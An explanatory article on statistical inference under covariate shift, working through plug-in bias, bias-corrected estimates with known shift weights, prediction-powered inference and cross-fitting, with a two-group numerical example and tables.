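# Confidence intervals under covariate shift and the role of cross-fitting

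## What is estimated, and why the usual interval misses after a covariate shift

Covariate shift occurs when two populations differ in the characteristics of their members, but the relationship between those characteristics and an outcome is the same in both. It arises when someone trains a statistical model on data from one population and uses it to estimate an average in another. *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who has health outcomes from New York City and wants to estimate the average for Raleigh, a very different city. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) mentions drug discovery, where chemists may choose which compounds to screen by their molecular features, so the screened compounds differ from the wider range of possible drugs.

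Anyone who acts on such an average also needs to know how far off it may be. The standard tool is a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method that should capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. When the data are a model's predictions in a shifted population, the usual method can capture the true value much less often than that.

### The two samples and the target average

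The source sample contains n observations from a population P, each with covariates X (recorded characteristics such as age or income) and an outcome Y. The target sample contains N observations from a population Q, each with covariates but no measured outcome. The target covariates are written Z to distinguish them from X.

The outcome regression μ(x) is the average outcome among source units with covariates x, and a prediction model f is an estimate of it. If the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 and 0, then μ(x) is the rate of yes among units with covariates x. Covariate shift means that X and Z follow different distributions while μ(x) is the same in both populations. Lang and colleagues assume more, that the whole distribution of the outcome at given covariates is the same, but equal means are enough for estimating an average. Neither assumption can be checked with the two samples, because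 the target sample has no outcomes.

The quantity to estimate is the average outcome in the target population,

θ = E_Q[μ(Z)],

where E_Q denotes an average over Q. A function called the shift weight, w(x), ties this quantity to the source. It is the density of covariate value x in the target divided by its density in the source, so a type of person three times as common in the target has weight 3, and a type half as common has weight 0.5. Averaging over the source with these weights gives the target average back:

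E_Q[μ(Z)] = E_P[w(X) μ(X)].

The identity fails if the target contains types of case that the source lacks, because computing the weight would require dividing by zero. The overlap condition therefore requires every type of case in the target to occur often enough in the source. Bruns-Smith and colleagues make "often enough" precise by requiring the average of w(X)² over the source to be finite.

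Both μ and w are nuisance functions, meaning that we must estimate them to get the answer but are not interested in them for their own sake. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of regression coefficients on control variables, which an economist needs to isolate the effect of a policy and then ignores.

The same set-up serves other averages. Replace μ(z) with the gap between a unit's expected outcome with a treatment and without it, and θ becomes the average treatment effect in the target population. Replace Y with a 1 for every case a classifier gets right and a 0 for every case it gets wrong, and θ becomes the classifier's accuracy there. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, work with a general formula m(Z, f) that is linear in the regression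 f, and for which small errors in f cause only small errors in the average. Every such target has a function α, its Riesz representer, with

E[m(Z, f)] = E_P[α(X) f(X)]

for every f whose square has a finite average over the source. For the plain target average, α is just the shift weight w.

### An interval for an average and an interval for one case

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across repeated samples. For an average of N independent values with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√N. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time.

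Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and nominal coverage is the share its user claims for it. Coverage is a property of the procedure, because any single interval either contains the true value or does not, and its user cannot tell which. In *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) define coverage as a probability over draws of the data set.

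Unlike a confidence interval, a prediction interval is a range for the outcome of one new case, and more data do not shrink it to a point. If 90% of a group recovers, the confidence interval for the recovery rate closes in on 0.9 as the number of patients grows. A 95% prediction set for the next patient still has to contain both "recovers" and "does not recover", because "recovers" alone would be right only 90% of the time.

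The two problems also have separate literatures under covariate shift. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) calls work on predictive intervals "related but distinct" from its own subject, inference about the regression function. One predictive method, weighted conformal prediction, was developed in 2019 for cases where the density ratio is known or accurately estimated. Everything below concerns intervals for an average.

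### Two naive estimates in a two-group example

Suppose that the only covariate is membership of group A or group B. The source population is 80% A and 20% B, and the target population is half and half. The true outcome rate is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, in both populations, so the covariate-shift condition holds exactly. The target average is

θ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The simplest estimate is the source average, the mean of the outcomes in the source sample. As the sample grows, it converges to the source population mean, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so more source data will not move it toward the target mean of 0.75.

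The plug-in estimate is the average of the model's predictions over the target covariates, (1/N) Σ f(Z_i). (Iyengar and colleagues instead use "plug-in" for scoring a model on its own training data.) If the model correctly predicts 0.9 for group A but predicts 0.7 for group B, the plug-in estimate converges to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. This is better than 0.84 because it uses the right mix of groups, but it is still off by 0.05.

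Half of the N = 10,000 target predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.7, so their standard deviation is 0.1 and the standard error of their mean is 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. The 95% interval runs from 0.798 to 0.802. The true value, 0.75, is fifty standard errors below the estimate of 0.8.

That standard error is computed correctly, but it measures only how much the average prediction would vary across samples of 10,000 target units. With so many units, it would vary little. The standard error does not account for the model overpredicting by 0.1 in group B.

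### Why a flexible model gets the target average wrong

A 0.1 error on group B is to be expected from a sensibly trained model. Flexible learners such as random forests, neural networks and penalised regressions need regularisation, which restrains how closely they follow the data, for example through a penalty on large coefficients, a limit on how finely a tree may split, or an early end to training. Without it, their predictions would vary greatly from one training sample to the next. Regularisation also pulls predictions toward simpler patterns, and it pulls those for rare types of case furthest, toward whatever holds for the common ones. Here it has pulled the prediction for group B up from 0.6 toward the overall source rate.

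That is often a good trade for prediction in the source population. The error on group B adds only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the average source prediction, but it adds 0.05 in the target, where half the people belong to group B. Bruns-Smith and colleagues describe how cross-validation on source data can smooth away the predictions for a combination of covariates that is rare in the source and very common in the target.

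Model selection causes a similar problem. If a selection step had dropped group membership, the model would predict 0.84 for everyone, and the plug-in estimate would again be the source average. Its standard error would be zero because identical predictions have no spread. Milder regularisation has a smaller effect of the same kind. At N = 10,000, the true rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would give a standard error of 0.0015, while the model's predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.001. Shrinking the predictions toward each other moved the estimate away from the truth and made the interval a third narrower.

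Bruns-Smith and colleagues used the 2018 American Community Survey to estimate average income at each age from 65 to 89, holding the other characteristics of the population fixed. The plug-in estimate from a kernel ridge regression (a penalised regression that can fit smooth curves) fell by about $11,000 over that range, and its confidence intervals narrowed at the highest ages. After a further fitting step on the residuals to correct bias, the age profile was much flatter and the intervals widened slightly at the oldest ages. No one knows the true profile, so this is only suggestive, but there is reason to distrust intervals that narrow where the shift is likely to be severe.

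A larger source sample generally does not solve the problem. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) showed why in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, using a regression with a treatment variable and many controls. The typical error of a regularised learner shrinks like n^(−φ), with φ below 1/2, while the standard error of an average shrinks like n^(−1/2). The bias can therefore grow like n^(1/2 − φ) relative to the standard error. For example, if φ = 1/4 and we ignore constants, the model error at n = 10,000 is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01, a ratio of 10. At n = 1,000,000 the ratio is about 32. Errors of opposite sign may partly cancel in the average, but the training procedure does not ensure this for a particular target.

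They also ran a simulation that looked easy for the learner, in which a random forest estimated a very smooth regression function of a few variables. The naive estimates still clustered well to one side of the true value, and the normal curve that ignored the bias fitted them badly. Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney (2021) call this problem plug-in bias in *On doubly robust inference for double machine learning* and warn that it can invalidate p-values as well as confidence intervals.

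Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues tested the plug-in under covariate shift. They ran 1,620 experiments across 27 versions of the regression function, drawing 10,000 source and 10,000 target observations at a time. They trained a neural network for between 2 and 500 passes over the data. Adding a correction computed from source outcomes consistently lowered the average bias and the overall error. The gain was largest for the briefly trained networks, which fits the explanation that regularisation biases the plug-in, since stopping training early is a form of regularisation.

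Ahrens and colleagues separate regularisation bias from overfitting bias, which arises when a function is evaluated on the observations used to fit it. Cross-fitting deals with overfitting bias by scoring each observation with a model fitted without it. It would not help with the 0.80 in the example, because the target sample played no part in training and the model is wrong about group B.

### Coverage as a function of the bias

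How much coverage does a given bias cost? Suppose the estimate is normally distributed around θ + B with standard deviation s, where B is the bias and s the standard error. Let b = B/s, the bias counted in standard errors. Then

(estimate − θ)/s = b + U,

where U is a standard normal variable. The interval contains θ exactly when the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, that is, when b + U is between −1.96 and 1.96. This is the same as U lying between −1.96 − b and 1.96 − b. With Φ(u) for the probability that U falls below u,

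coverage = Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b).

Only the ratio b matters. The sign of the bias makes no difference to coverage, though it decides on which side the interval misses. For an upward bias:

| Bias in standard errors, b | Coverage of the 95% interval | Interval lies wholly above the truth | Interval lies wholly below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
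| 1 | 83% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 51.6% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 85.1% | under 0.1% |

A bias of half a standard error does little harm to the coverage of a 95% interval. A bias of one standard error, which many people would dismiss as noise, more than triples the rate of misses, and almost all of them fall on the same side. With a bias of two standard errors, the interval contains the true value slightly less than half the time.

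In the two-group example, b is 50 and coverage is practically zero. With only 100 target observations, the standard error would be 0.01 and b would be 5, for a coverage of about one in a thousand. Collecting more target data lowers coverage because the bias stays at 0.05 while the interval narrows around the wrong value. Large N and tiny standard errors are typical, since target covariates are often easy to collect without having to measure an outcome.

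Kaplan and Liu (2025), in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators*, derive a more general version of the formula that allows the interval's width to come from a different standard error. They point out that an interval centred on a biased estimate, with that estimate's own standard error, always covers θ less often than it should, because it is a correct interval for the estimate's expected value, which is not θ. In one of their numerical cases, an unbiased estimator has standard error 1, and a biased one has bias 0.5 and standard error 0.5. The biased estimator has half the mean squared error, but its own 95% interval has b = 1 and covers θ 83% of the time.

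Their remedy is to centre the interval on the biased estimate but keep the unbiased estimator's wider standard error, which raises coverage to 99.8% in this case. This requires an unbiased estimator, which the plug-in user does not have readily available.

Another option is to widen the interval to allow for bias. Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, do this when combining several studies, each with an unknown bias. Given an upper limit on b, they replace 1.96 with the 95th percentile of |b + U|, which is about 2.65 for a limit of 1. In the two-group example, a limit of 50 gives an interval from 0.748 to 0.852, which contains the true value. But using that limit requires knowing that the model is off by no more than 0.05, and target covariates without outcomes can't establish this. Zou and Ding treat the limit as an assumption and report intervals for a range of limits. The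 source sample makes it possible to avoid assuming a limit, because its outcomes reveal the model's errors, and a suitably weighted average of those errors can correct the plug-in estimate.

### Where the methods came from

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced the term "covariate shift" and proposed giving each source observation a weight based on the density ratio when fitting a model meant for the target. If the family of models contains the true one, the ordinary unweighted fit is optimal in large samples, so weighting is unnecessary. In the two-group example, a model with a free rate for each group and no penalty would learn 0.9 and 0.6 from the source sample without weights. For misspecified models and moderate samples, Shimodaira used an information criterion to choose a compromise between full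 weighting and none. Later work in machine learning mostly focused on estimating the weights, but Lang and colleagues note that a few source observations with very large weights can still make the result unstable.

Statisticians had already studied the same problem under other names. In a survey with missing answers, the people who answered are the source and the full population is the target, provided that answering depends only on recorded characteristics. When a study estimates how treated people would have fared without treatment, the untreated are the source and the treated are the target. In the mid-1990s, James Robins and coauthors combined an outcome model with weights in a single estimator for such problems. Its advantage is double robustness, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth if either the outcome regression or the weight is estimated consistently, even if the other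 is wrong.

Robins also wrote a 2016 paper with Chernozhukov and Chetverikov that adapted this kind of estimator to modern machine learning and paired it with cross-fitting. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues then extended the approach to cases where the source and target samples are separate and have different covariate distributions.

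## Correcting a fixed model when the shift weights are known

The correction is easiest to analyse when the shift weight w(x) is known exactly and the model f is fixed, meaning that it was chosen without using either sample. A pretrained language model is fixed in this sense, and so is a regression fitted to last year's records. Under these conditions, the weighted correction removes the bias of any model, however poor.

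### The identity behind the correction

For every fixed f,

θ = E_Q[f(Z)] + E_P[w(X)(Y − f(X))].

The plug-in estimate converges to E_Q[f(Z)], and the other term is the correction. The proof takes two lines:

E_P[w(X)(Y − f(X))] = E_P[w(X)(μ(X) − f(X))]

= E_Q[μ(Z) − f(Z)] = θ − E_Q[f(Z)].

The first line follows from averaging over outcomes at given covariates. Among source units with the same x, w(x) and f(x) are constants and Y averages to μ(x). The second line follows from the defining property of the shift weight, that weighting by w turns a source average into a target average, applied to the model's error μ − f. Besides covariate shift and overlap, the proof needs only that Y and f(X) have finite mean squares, so f need not be close to μ.

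Because μ is the same in both populations, so is the model's average error at a given x. The source residuals Y − f(X) can therefore stand in for the unseen errors in the target.

In the two-group example, group A makes up 80% of the source and 50% of the target, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Group B has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A source sample of 1,000 that matches the population shares exactly has 800 people from group A, of whom 720 have outcome 1. The model predicts 0.9 for everyone in group A, so their residuals sum to 720 × 0.1 − 80 × 0.9 = 0. Of the 200 people from group B, 120 have outcome 1. The model predicts 0.7 for everyone in group B, so their residuals sum to 120 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.7 = −20. Multiplying by the weight of 2.5 gives −50, and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of −0.05. Adding this to the model's average prediction on the target, 0.80, gives 0.75, the true target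 average.

Without the weights, the correction would be −20/1,000 = −0.02, and the estimate would fall only to 0.78. The mean of the unweighted residuals is the model's average error in the source, where group B is rare.

### The estimate, its variance and the interval

Replacing the two averages in the identity with sample averages gives the corrected estimate:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Z_i) + (1/n) Σ w(X_j)(Y_j − f(X_j)).

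Its expected value is exactly θ at every sample size. If the two samples are independent, their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var_Q(f(Z))/N + Var_P(w(X)(Y − f(X)))/n.

We call these the target part and the labelled part. To build a 95% interval, the analyst puts the sample variances of the N predictions and the n weighted residuals into the formula for V̂ and reports θ̂ ± 1.96√V̂. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, prove that the coverage of this interval approaches 95% as n and N grow. The result holds for any relative growth rate and requires only finite variances. For a given n, the coverage is approximate because it relies on the average of the weighted residuals being close to normally distributed.

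In the example with n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the weighted residuals have variance 0.338 and the predictions have variance 0.01. The standard error is

√(0.338/1,000 + 0.01/10,000) ≈ 0.0184.

An estimate of 0.75 then has an interval from 0.714 to 0.786. The plug-in interval was eighteen times narrower and missed the true value. Nearly all of the corrected interval's width comes from the 1,000 labelled observations. Group B makes up a fifth of those observations but contributes more than nine-tenths of the variance, because its weight of 2.5 is squared in the variance.

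An analyst could instead skip the model and average the reweighted outcomes w(X)Y, which is the same as setting f = 0 everywhere. This estimate is also unbiased, with a standard error of 0.0217, but it would need about 38% more labels to match the corrected estimate's precision.

### What a better model buys

The table applies the correction to five models in the two-group example, with the same sample sizes throughout.

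| Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Plug-in converges to | Correction | Corrected value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 (the true rates) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0182 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0184 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.0198 |
| 0 | 0 (no model) | 0 | +0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0217 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0273 |

Every model leads to 0.75, including the one in the last row, which ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The term b in the coverage formula is zero in every row. The choice of model affects only the standard error and hence the width of the interval.

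The labelled part of the variance splits into two pieces:

Var_P(w(X)(Y − f(X))) = Var_P(w(X)(Y − μ(X))) + Var_P(w(X)(μ(X) − f(X))).

The split works because Y − μ(X) averages to zero at every x, so it is uncorrelated with anything that depends on x alone. The piece with Y − μ(X) comes from noise in the outcomes and does not depend on f. The piece with μ(X) − f(X) comes from the model's errors and is zero when f = μ, so the true regression gives the smallest possible labelled part.

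In the example, the noise term is 0.328 and the model's overprediction for group B adds 0.010. Fixing that overprediction would reduce the standard error only from 0.0184 to 0.0182, because yes-or-no outcomes are noisy even when the model's predicted rates are exact. The same overprediction had reduced the plug-in interval's coverage to zero.

The target part of the variance instead depends on Var_Q(f(Z)), which grows with the spread of the predictions. This hardly matters when N is much larger than n. With samples of similar size, there is a trade-off between the two parts, and the true regression no longer gives the smallest total variance. For a mean without covariate shift, Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues show that the best predictor is μ multiplied by N/(N + n), plus any constant. With equal sample sizes, the best predictions therefore vary half as much as the true regression.

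### Where known weights come from

Analysts usually know the weights because they, or someone else, chose the rule that decided which units ended up in the labelled sample. Survey designers set the probability of including each type of household. An analyst with a limited budget may decide to label some cases more often than others. Suppose the analyst draws units from the target population and labels a unit with covariates x with probability τ(x), without regard to its outcome. If τ̄ is the average labelling probability, the shift weight is

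w(x) = τ̄/τ(x).

The two-group example could have arisen if the analyst labelled 16% of group A and 4% of group B in a population split evenly between them. The average labelling rate is then 10%, the labelled sample is 80% A and 20% B, and the weights are 0.10/0.16 = 0.625 for A and 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 for B.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) includes a method for labels sampled separately within strata, which computes the interval by repeatedly redrawing labelled and unlabelled units within each stratum. The labelling rule can also depend on the model. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) prioritize labelling cases where the model is uncertain and rely on its predictions where it is confident. Their intervals remain valid, and the method reaches the same accuracy with far fewer labels than methods that fix the sampling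 in advance. They tested it on opinion polling, census and protein data.

In a randomised trial, the protocol fixes each participant's probability of treatment. Outside trials, lotteries and algorithms that break ties at random also fix these probabilities. In economics, a counterfactual model may specify both the current and counterfactual distributions of a variable, so their ratio is known.

These cases do not all involve a simple target average, and the correction then uses the Riesz representer α(x) in place of w(x). With m(z, f) for the quantity computed from the predictions, the corrected estimate becomes

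θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m(Z_i, f) + (1/n) Σ α(X_j)(Y_j − f(X_j)).

The two-line proof still applies because the representer turns the regression error μ − f into the error in the target quantity. In the table below, which follows Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, d is 1 for treated units and 0 for untreated units, c is the other covariates, and π(c) is the probability of treatment.

| Target quantity | What the analyst knows | m(z, f) | Riesz representer α(x) |
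|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without shift | Labels are a random sample | f(z) | 1 |
| Average treatment effect in a randomised trial | Treatment probability π(c) | f(1, c) − f(0, c) | d/π(c) − (1 − d)/(1 − π(c)) |
| Mean under covariate shift | Shift weight w(x) | f(z) | w(x) |

In a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin, the representer is 2 for treated participants and −2 for untreated ones. The correction is roughly the average residual among the treated minus the average residual among the untreated. If the model overstates outcomes equally in both arms, the errors cancel and the correction is near zero. To estimate the effect in a population with different covariates, the analyst multiplies the representer by the known density ratio of the covariates.

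The correction is exact for any model because the weights are known. If the weights have to be estimated, their estimation error multiplies the model's error.

### Prediction-powered inference

Much recent work on this estimate is called prediction-powered inference, a name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). They had in mind scientists with a few trusted measurements and a very large number of machine predictions. In their basic setting both samples come from the same population, so every weight is 1 and the correction is the plain average residual. They call the model's average error the rectifier.

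They tested the method on data sets where the true answer was known, hiding most of the labels and comparing the plug-in interval, an interval from the labelled data alone, and the corrected interval. The plug-in interval missed the true value in every application. The corrected interval covered it and was narrower than the labelled-only interval. In one test, they used about 1.36 million images that volunteers had classified to check whether more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. Ruling out 20% or less took 189 labels with the correction and 449 without a model. A similar test of whether any of the Amazon forest had been lost between 2000 and 2015 took 21 labels with the correction and 35 without a model.

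The same paper extends the method to covariate shift with a known weight. The experiment used 2019 census records from California, with the unlabelled sample drawn so that women had sampling weight 0.8 and men 0.2. A tree-based model trained on the previous year's data predicted income from age and sex. The target was the slope in a regression of income on age in the shifted population. The corrected method needed 177 labels to reject the hypothesis that the slope was at most $800 per year of age, while the labelled-only method needed 282. Because the researchers created the shift themselves, the weights were known exactly, and the experiment gives no evidence about weights estimated from data.

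Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues trace the prediction-powered estimate of a mean to the much older difference estimator in survey sampling, and note its resemblance to the estimators Robins and coauthors developed for missing data. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show that it belongs to that family. The missing-data methods estimate the outcome regression as part of the procedure and can reach the lowest possible variance if they estimate it well. Prediction-powered inference uses whatever model it is given, so it reaches the lowest variance only if that model equals the true regression, which Zou and colleagues consider unrealistic.

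### Tuning how far to trust the predictions

A bad enough model makes the interval wider than using no model. In the example, the model that predicts 0 for group A and 1 for group B gives a standard error of 0.0273, against 0.0217 for reweighted outcomes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for a mean without shift when labels are a small fraction of the data. The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the labelled data alone when Var(f(X)) is less than twice Cov(Y, f(X)). Predictions that vary a lot without following the outcomes fail this condition.

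Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address the problem with a multiplier λ on the predictions. With known weights, the tuned estimate is

θ̂(λ) = (1/n) Σ w(X_j)Y_j + λ [(1/N) Σ f(Z_i) − (1/n) Σ w(X_j) f(X_j)].

Setting λ = 0 ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the corrected estimate. The variance is a quadratic function of λ, and Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues give the value that minimises it:

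λ* = Cov_P(w(X)Y, w(X)f(X)) / [Var_P(w(X)f(X)) + (n/N) Var_Q(f(Z))].

When every weight is 1, this reduces to the formula in *PPI++*, Cov(Y, f(X)) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f(X))].

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic illustrate the gain with a simulation in which the outcome is a standard normal variable and the prediction is the outcome plus noise. If the noise has the same variance as the outcome, the full correction (λ = 1) has the same labelled variance as using no model. The best λ, close to one half, halves that variance. If the noise has four times the variance of the outcome, λ = 1 quadruples the labelled variance, while a λ near 0.2 still reduces it by about a fifth. When the predictions have almost no noise, the best λ is close to 1.

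In the two-group example, λ* is about 0.79 for the model that predicts 0.9 and 0.7, and the standard error falls from 0.0184 to 0.0181. For the backward model, λ* is about 0.37 and the standard error falls from 0.0273 to 0.0182. A poor model does not usually recover this fully. The labelled part of the variance is smallest when the weighted error w(x)(μ(x) − λf(x)) is the same at every x, which a single multiplier can achieve with two groups but generally not with many.

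Tuning with a fixed λ preserves validity, because λf is also a fixed model and the identity holds for every fixed model. For the case without shift, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the labels.

In practice, analysts estimate λ from the same labels, which breaks that independence. The effect is small. Write λ̂ for the estimated multiplier. Then

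θ̂(λ̂) − θ̂(λ*) = (λ̂ − λ*) [(1/N) Σ f(Z_i) − (1/n) Σ w(X_j) f(X_j)].

The bracket is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, E_Q[f(Z)], so it has mean zero however bad the model is. Its typical size shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. The factor λ̂ − λ* also shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so the product becomes negligible next to the standard error. In the example with the 0.9 and 0.7 predictions, the bracket has a standard deviation of about 0.015. If λ̂ differed from λ* by 0.05, the estimate would typically move by 0.00075, about 4% of a standard error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that coverage approaches the nominal level even if λ̂ converges to a value other than the best one, although the interval is then wider than it would be with the best λ.

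Simulations agree with the theory. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that tests based on the tuned estimate had false-positive rates between 4% and 6%, close to the nominal 5%. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues tested the tuned and untuned corrections on a cash-transfer trial that paid 1,000 low-income American adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each participant's outcomes from the survey taken before the payments began. The researchers repeatedly drew samples in which only 10% of the records had outcomes, and compared the estimates with the effect in the full data. Across fourteen outcomes, the untuned correction reduced the variance by 19.6% on average compared with labelled data alone, and its intervals had 95.0% coverage. Tuning raised the reduction to 21.0%, with 94.9% coverage.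 These gains may not carry over to other settings because this was one trial, the researchers selected outcomes with detectable effects, and the language model was trained after the results were public.

The guarantee that tuning never loses precision holds only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance of the tuned estimate of a mean when λ is chosen on a separate part of the sample. The tuned estimate is more precise than one from the labelled data alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds a threshold that depends on n. Below that threshold, estimating λ adds more variance than the predictions remove.

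A single multiplier can adapt only a little to the particular labels in the sample, but a flexible model fitted to the same labels can adapt much more. If the model reproduces every source outcome exactly, all the residuals are zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate equals the plug-in estimate.

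## How cross-fitting works, step by step

The weighted correction removes the bias of any model fixed in advance. Often no such model exists for the outcome, so the analyst has to fit one. The source labels are usually the only outcomes available for fitting, and the correction needs them too. Using the same labels for both can undo the correction completely.

### Fitting and correcting with the same labels

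Suppose the two-group example has one more covariate, such as a blood measurement recorded so precisely that no two people share a value. It is unrelated to the outcome and has the same distribution in both populations, so the shift weights stay at 0.625 for group A and 2.5 for group B. A very flexible learner can now distinguish every person in the source sample. Suppose the fitted model returns a source person's own outcome when given that person's covariates, and returns 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the group, for anyone else. Statisticians call a model interpolating if it reproduces its training outcomes exactly. Fully grown decision trees and large neural networks can do this.

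All 1,000 source residuals are then zero, so the estimate equals the plug-in value of 0.80. The variance formula also fails, because the zero residuals contribute no variance. Only the target part remains, so the reported standard error drops from 0.0184 to 0.001, and the interval again runs from 0.798 to 0.802. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues cite the interpolating model as their reason for not evaluating a predictor on the labels it was trained on.

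Even without any bias, the missing variance would make the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose that for new people the model returns the outcome rates of the source sample, about 0.9 and 0.6. Its estimate of the target average is then centred on 0.75. But those rates come from only 800 and 200 people, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.018. The reported standard error is 0.0015, and an interval based on it contains the true average only about 13% of the time.

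Partial overfitting causes the same problem to a lesser degree. In many learners, including random forests and nearest-neighbour averages, a training case's own outcome counts towards its own prediction. Suppose this closes 30% of the gap between the outcome and the prediction that a new person in the same group would get. Every source residual is then 30% too small. The correction in the example shrinks from −0.05 to −0.035, the estimate becomes 0.765, and the standard error falls to 0.0129. The bias is 1.16 standard errors, which lowers coverage to about 79% without any visible sign in the output.

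This is overfitting bias, also called own-observation bias, which Ahrens and colleagues distinguish from regularisation bias. It comes from the statistical dependence between the model's errors and the observations used to evaluate it.

### The algorithm

Cross-fitting removes the dependence by evaluating every source observation with a model fitted without it. With known shift weights, the steps are these:

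1. Divide the n source observations at random into K folds of about equal size, I_1 to I_K. Let n_k be the number of observations in fold k.
2. For each fold k, fit the model on the source observations in the other K − 1 folds. Call the result f̂_k.
3. Compute the fold's estimate. Average the predictions of f̂_k over all N target observations, and add the average weighted residual of f̂_k on the held-out fold.
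4. Average the K fold estimates in proportion to fold size.
5. Estimate the variance and form the interval.

The fold estimate in step 3 is

θ̂_k = (1/N) Σ_i f̂_k(Z_i) + (1/n_k) Σ_{j in I_k} w(X_j)(Y_j − f̂_k(X_j)),

and step 4 gives θ̂_CF = Σ_k (n_k/n) θ̂_k. For a treatment effect or another target, m(Z_i, f̂_k) replaces the prediction and the Riesz representer α(X_j) replaces the weight.

Collecting terms gives an expression close to the corrected estimate for a fixed model. Let f̄(z) = Σ_k (n_k/n) f̂_k(z) be the average of the K fitted models at z, and let k(j) be the fold that contains source observation j. Then

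θ̂_CF = (1/N) Σ_i f̄(Z_i) + (1/n) Σ_j w(X_j)(Y_j − f̂_k(j)(X_j)).

The variance estimate is

V̂_CF = (1/N) Var_i[f̄(Z_i)] + (1/n) Var_j[w(X_j)(Y_j − f̂_k(j)(X_j))],

where Var_i is the sample variance over the target observations and Var_j the sample variance over the source observations. The 95% interval is θ̂_CF ± 1.96√V̂_CF.

In the source part of the formula, each observation has a single residual, from the model fitted without it, so all n residuals go into one sample variance. In the target part, each observation has K predictions, and the formula averages them before taking the variance because those averages are the numbers that enter the estimate. Treating the K models' target averages as independent would wrongly divide the target part by K. They all come from the same N people, so if those people happen to include too many from group A, all K averages are too high together. Computing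 K separate variances and averaging them would make the target part slightly too large, because differences between the models partly cancel when their predictions are averaged.

The table shows five-fold cross-fitting with the interpolating learner in the two-group example. Each fold has 160 people from group A and 40 from group B. For people outside its training folds, each fitted model predicts their group's rate in those folds, plus 0.1 for group B because of regularisation. Half the target sample is in each group.

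| Fold | Group A with outcome 1 (of 160) | Group B with outcome 1 (of 40) | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Target average | Correction | Fold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 22 | 0.897 | 0.713 | 0.805 | −0.073 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 142 | 27 | 0.903 | 0.681 | 0.792 | −0.011 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 145 | 23 | 0.898 | 0.706 | 0.802 | −0.062 | 0.741 |
| 4 | 143 | 25 | 0.902 | 0.694 | 0.798 | −0.038 | 0.759 |
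| 5 | 144 | 23 | 0.900 | 0.706 | 0.803 | −0.066 | 0.738 |
| Average | | | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.800 | −0.050 | 0.750 |

Differences of 0.001 are due to rounding. Each model still reproduces its own training outcomes exactly, but it predicts only for people outside its training data, so the correction of −0.05 returns. The fold estimates range from 0.731 to 0.781, which is ordinary scatter because an estimate from 200 labels has a standard error of about 0.041. The pooled estimate is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.0185, and its interval runs from 0.714 to 0.786, the same as for a model fixed in advance.

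### Why the held-out fold gives an unbiased correction

Take one fold k and hold its training observations fixed. The model f̂_k is then a particular function, as fixed as one bought from an outside supplier. The held-out observations played no part in choosing it, so they are still independent draws from P, and the target observations are still independent draws from Q. The identity for fixed models therefore applies to f̂_k:

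E[θ̂_k | f̂_k] = θ.

This holds for any training data, so each fold estimate also has expectation θ over all possible training data. The average of the K fold estimates therefore has expectation θ too.

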